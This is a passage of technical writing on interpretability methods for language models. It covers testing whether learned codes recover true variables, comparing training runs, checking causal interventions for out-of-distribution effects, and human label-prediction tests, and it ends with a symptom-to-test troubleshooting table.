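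Detecting small differences still requires large samples. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% gives a significant result only 56% of the time with 2,000 test points, but 99% of the time with 10,000. If the test finds a difference between the codes and the prior, the inputs the classifier labels most confidently show where they differ.

The same method tests whether codes are independent by comparing the real code vectors with artificial ones, made by shuffling each code separately across inputs. This catches dependence that the Latent Predictability Score can miss.

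Passing these tests doesn't identify anything. The norm-dependent rotation of a Gaussian would pass all of them.

### Recovering planted variables

The most direct way to test identification is to use data for which the answer is known:

1. Draw ten latent variables from a chosen distribution, with related pairs if the objective needs them.
2. Pass them through a random network that outputs 4,096 numbers, and add noise.
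3. Train the encoder exactly as on real activations.
4. On held-out data, fit a linear regression that predicts each true variable from the codes, and record $R^2$.

The random network must be nonlinear enough. Otherwise, the first ten principal components may recover the variables without any training, so one should compute their $R^2$ too. Applying the norm-dependent rotation to pairs of variables before the random network makes the test harder. An autoencoder with only an MMD penalty is then a useful control, because its loss doesn't favour the true variables over the rotated ones. If it recovers the true variables anyway, either the test is too easy or the architecture happens to favour them.

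The regression should be linear because a flexible one could undo the norm-dependent rotation and report an $R^2$ of 1. Even a linear regression can mislead. Let the true variables be independent and standard normal, and let the codes be

$$c_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad c_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Then $z_1=(c_1+c_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2=(c_1-c_2)/\sqrt2$, so $R^2$ is 1 for both variables. But each code mixes the two variables equally, and its correlation with either one is only 0.71 in absolute value.

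Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied such scores on artificial codes whose relation to the truth they controlled. The most common score in the papers they reviewed was the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each variable with one code and averages the absolute correlations. It detects the rotation but has blind spots of its own, as the two-variable case shows:

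| Codes | Linear $R^2$, averaged over the variables | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $c_1$ and $c_2$ | 1 | 0.71 |
| $z_1$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| $z$ turned by $\pi\lVert z\rVert$ | 0.01 | at most 0.1 |

MCC is 1 in the third row because it covers only variables that can be paired with a code. The two scores together distinguish all four cases.

MCC also rises when the true variables are correlated. The same encoder, with codes $2z_1+z_2$ and $z_1+2z_2$, has an MCC of 0.89 when the variables are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend $R^2$ for correlated variables. They also report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many codes as samples. Their approximate formula for the chance level, $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ for $m$ codes and $n$ samples, gives a much lower value of 0.18 for 4,096 codes and 500 samples. Scoring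 random codes of the same size is safer than relying on either figure.

Once the encoder recovers the planted variables, one can break the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | How to break it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian variables | Make some heavy-tailed, on–off or zero for 99% of inputs | Whether a code still preserves the order of a variable's values when $R^2$ falls |
| Right number of codes | Train with 5 codes and with 20 | Which variables disappear, and whether the participation ratio reveals the mismatch |
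| Informative pairs | Let one variable change at random within pairs, or replace some pairs with unrelated inputs | How many bad pairs the encoder tolerates, and whether it loses only the affected variable |
| Enough data | Shrink the dataset, then the batch | The size at which recovery fails, compared with the real dataset |

Changing one assumption at a time makes failures easier to explain. In the robot-arm test by Klindt and colleagues, failures were harder to explain because the recordings violated several assumptions at once.

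Testing the procedure on planted activations shows that it can work and what its failures look like, but can't show that real activations resemble the planted ones.

### Agreement between training runs

On real activations there is no truth to regress on, but one can train the encoder several times and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues call a representation *statistically identifiable* if every perfectly trained encoder gives the same codes up to a simple transformation, and *structurally identifiable* if those codes also match the variables that generated the data. Both definitions allow an error $\epsilon$. For two encoders $f$ and $f'$, the statistical version requires

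$$\lVert f-h\circ f'\rVert\le\epsilon$$

for some $h$ in an agreed class, such as rotations. The structural version replaces $f$ with the true variables.

Encoders provably agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift if the rest of the network has a determined output and nearly preserves distances. The error is proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$, where the network after the encoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. The condition on distances rules out mistakes like the norm-dependent rotation, which makes a short step away from the origin 3.3 times as long at distance 1. If the codes are also independent and non-Gaussian, linear ICA removes the remaining rotation.

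Structural identifiability also requires that the process that generated the data itself nearly preserve distances and that the autoencoder reconstruct perfectly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distance condition is hard to test, and their theory does not cover finite samples.

The table shows how closely pairs of networks trained separately on the same data agree. It gives the average distance between their matched representations as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space.

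| Transformation | Pythia-160M (language model) | ResNet-18 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| Best reordering of coordinates | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| ICA, fitted without matching inputs | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Best rotation and scale | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

ICA closed only a quarter of the gap between reordering and rotation for the language model, compared with nearly 60% for a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images. The two language models therefore shared much of their geometry but not a set of axes that ICA could reliably find.

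ICA did better when tested against known factors. On four image datasets, the average score for the extent to which each code tracks a single factor rose from 0.39 for a plain autoencoder to 0.65 when ICA was applied to it. A $\beta$-VAE scored 0.59. The study used the true factors to help choose settings, as several earlier studies had.

A rotation that finds real axes in activations should beat a random rotation on some task that depends on those axes. Nelson and colleagues made this comparison on cell images. They whitened the codes of a large pretrained model, rotated them either by ICA or at random, and tested whether classifiers trained on the rotated codes could detect a genetic change in unseen experimental batches. ICA beat the random rotation for all six genes, by 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC.

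For a kernel-trained encoder, one would use half of the held-out data to fit the best reordering, the best rotation and the best linear map between the codes from two runs, then measure the error of each on the other half. The individual codes are stable if the runs agree after reordering, but if they agree only after a rotation, the result supports claims only about the space the codes span. Zheng and colleagues say that a distributional criterion can provide no more than this for Gaussian variables.

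Codes that are stable across runs can still be wrong, since principal component analysis gives the same components every time, whether or not they mean anything. Repeating the comparison on another language model helps separate properties of text from quirks of one network, although a variable that appears in only one model may still be real in that model.

### Changing a variable inside the network

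A variable can be stable and readable from activations even if the language model never uses it. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher encodes an activation, changes one code, decodes both the old and the new code vectors, and adds the new output minus the old to the original activation. This keeps whatever the decoder fails to reconstruct. The language model then continues from the altered activation. The researcher should write down the expected change in behaviour beforehand, and compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size. If the encoder was trained without a decoder, the researcher needs to fit one before running this test.

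*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that a successful intervention is evidence of causation but may not reveal the whole mechanism. A more basic problem is that the model may never produce the altered activation without the intervention.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods shift activations away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns directions along which swapping components between inputs produces a chosen output. This shift is hard to avoid. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$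 with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which lies outside the disc at a distance of about $1.41r$ from the origin.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* if later computation ignores it, as when a weight matrix maps the added vector to zero. It is *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave silent. In their example, activations have four coordinates, and one later unit computes

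$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The unit is zero on all natural activations of both classes. Class B includes $(0,0,1,0)$, and the difference between the class averages is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. Adding the two gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$. The unit then outputs 0.5, and the network classifies the result as class A. This answer came from a unit that plays no part in recognising class A, even though the intervention appears to confirm that the direction controls the class. A divergence can also be dormant, leaving the output unchanged in the contexts tested but changing it in others. Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim, since someone who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway produced it.

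Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS training on the distance between each altered activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On a synthetic task, a modified version of the penalty, used alone, cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also improved transfer to classes not used in training. However, the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no reliable way to tell them apart.

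Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations could identify interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four language models, so they knew which interventions relied on them. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting successes that came through a planted pathway. Those successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A small MMD between altered and natural activations would therefore be weak evidence that an intervention worked through the right mechanism.

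Their alternative restricts each later neuron to the range of values it takes on natural inputs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of ordinary successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The share rose to about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, for a version of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions. DAS searches for any direction that changes the output, so it easily finds shortcuts. An encoder trained only on activations does not search this way, which is an advantage.

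Changes to a code should keep its value within the range it takes on real text. A nonlinear decoder may also help, because it can follow a curved surface of natural activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that moving activations in a straight line pushed a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while following the curve kept them much closer to it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses the same kind of curved path for its causal tests.

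### Predictions by people

A variable that passes every test so far may still be of no use to anyone. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define a function $m$ as interpretable to a user, represented by a function $h$, if some translation $\tau$ satisfies

$$\tau(m(x))=h(\tau(x))$$

for every input $x$. One can run the function and translate its output into human terms, or translate the input and let the person work out the answer. Both routes must give the same result. For a code labelled "hostility", $m$ could be the language model's response to raising the code, and $h$ a person's prediction of that response from the label.

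Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user and is a matter of degree, since the two routes may agree on only some inputs. They may agree on the examples used to choose a label and still disagree on others. Even 100 on–off inputs have about $10^{30}$ combinations, which is too many to check. A code of ten on–off variables has only 1,024, so a short code makes the check feasible if it keeps the relevant information.

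In a practical test, one person reads texts with high and low values of the code and writes a label for it. Another person sees only the label and a new pair of texts, and guesses which text has the higher value. Random guessing is right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points over 200 pairs.

People can beat chance on this test even when a code's label is only partly right. Suppose a code labeled "formality" mixes formality and hostility equally. If the two properties are independent and Gaussian, a person who judges formality perfectly would still choose correctly 75% of the time. Researchers should therefore edit some of the new pairs so that hostility varies while formality stays fixed. A code that measures formality should barely change within these pairs.

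A model can predict correctly even when its inferred variables are mislabeled. In one of Barbiero and colleagues' examples, the labels for "zero" and "one" are swapped and the prediction is still correct. A few inputs with known values are enough to show which label belongs to which value.

There may also be more than one correct set of variables. Joshi and colleagues describe a circuit in which voltage equals current times resistance. Either a single code for voltage or a pair of codes for current and resistance would be correct. Which is better depends on how the description will be used.

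### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The MMD is low, but a classifier separates codes from the prior | The kernel is too weak | Inspect the inputs the classifier is surest about, and retrain with another kernel |
| Codes match the prior, but linear $R^2$ on planted variables is low | The objective does not identify the variables, or there is too little data | Increase the data, then add pairs, views or interventions |
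| $R^2$ is near 1, but MCC is well below 1 | Each code mixes several variables | Try ICA if the variables are not Gaussian, or use differences in how fast they change |
| MCC is near 1, but $R^2$ is low | The encoder dropped some variables | Add codes, and check that the pairs preserve the missing variables |
| Planted recovery works, but runs on real activations disagree | Real activations violate an assumption, or the dataset is too small | Break assumptions in the planted test until the same disagreement appears |
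| Runs agree only after a rotation | The target distribution has no preferred axes | Interpret the whole subspace, or compare ICA with a random rotation |
| Runs agree, but the label fails on new texts | The code tracks a mixture or a correlated property | Edit texts so that the suspected properties vary separately |
| Changing the code does not change behaviour | The model does not use the variable at that layer, or the decoder misses it | Replace the whole activation with one from a suitable input, then try other layers |
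| Behaviour changes as predicted, but the effect vanishes when later neurons stay in their natural range | The intervention used a hidden pathway | Make a smaller change, or follow the surface of natural activations |
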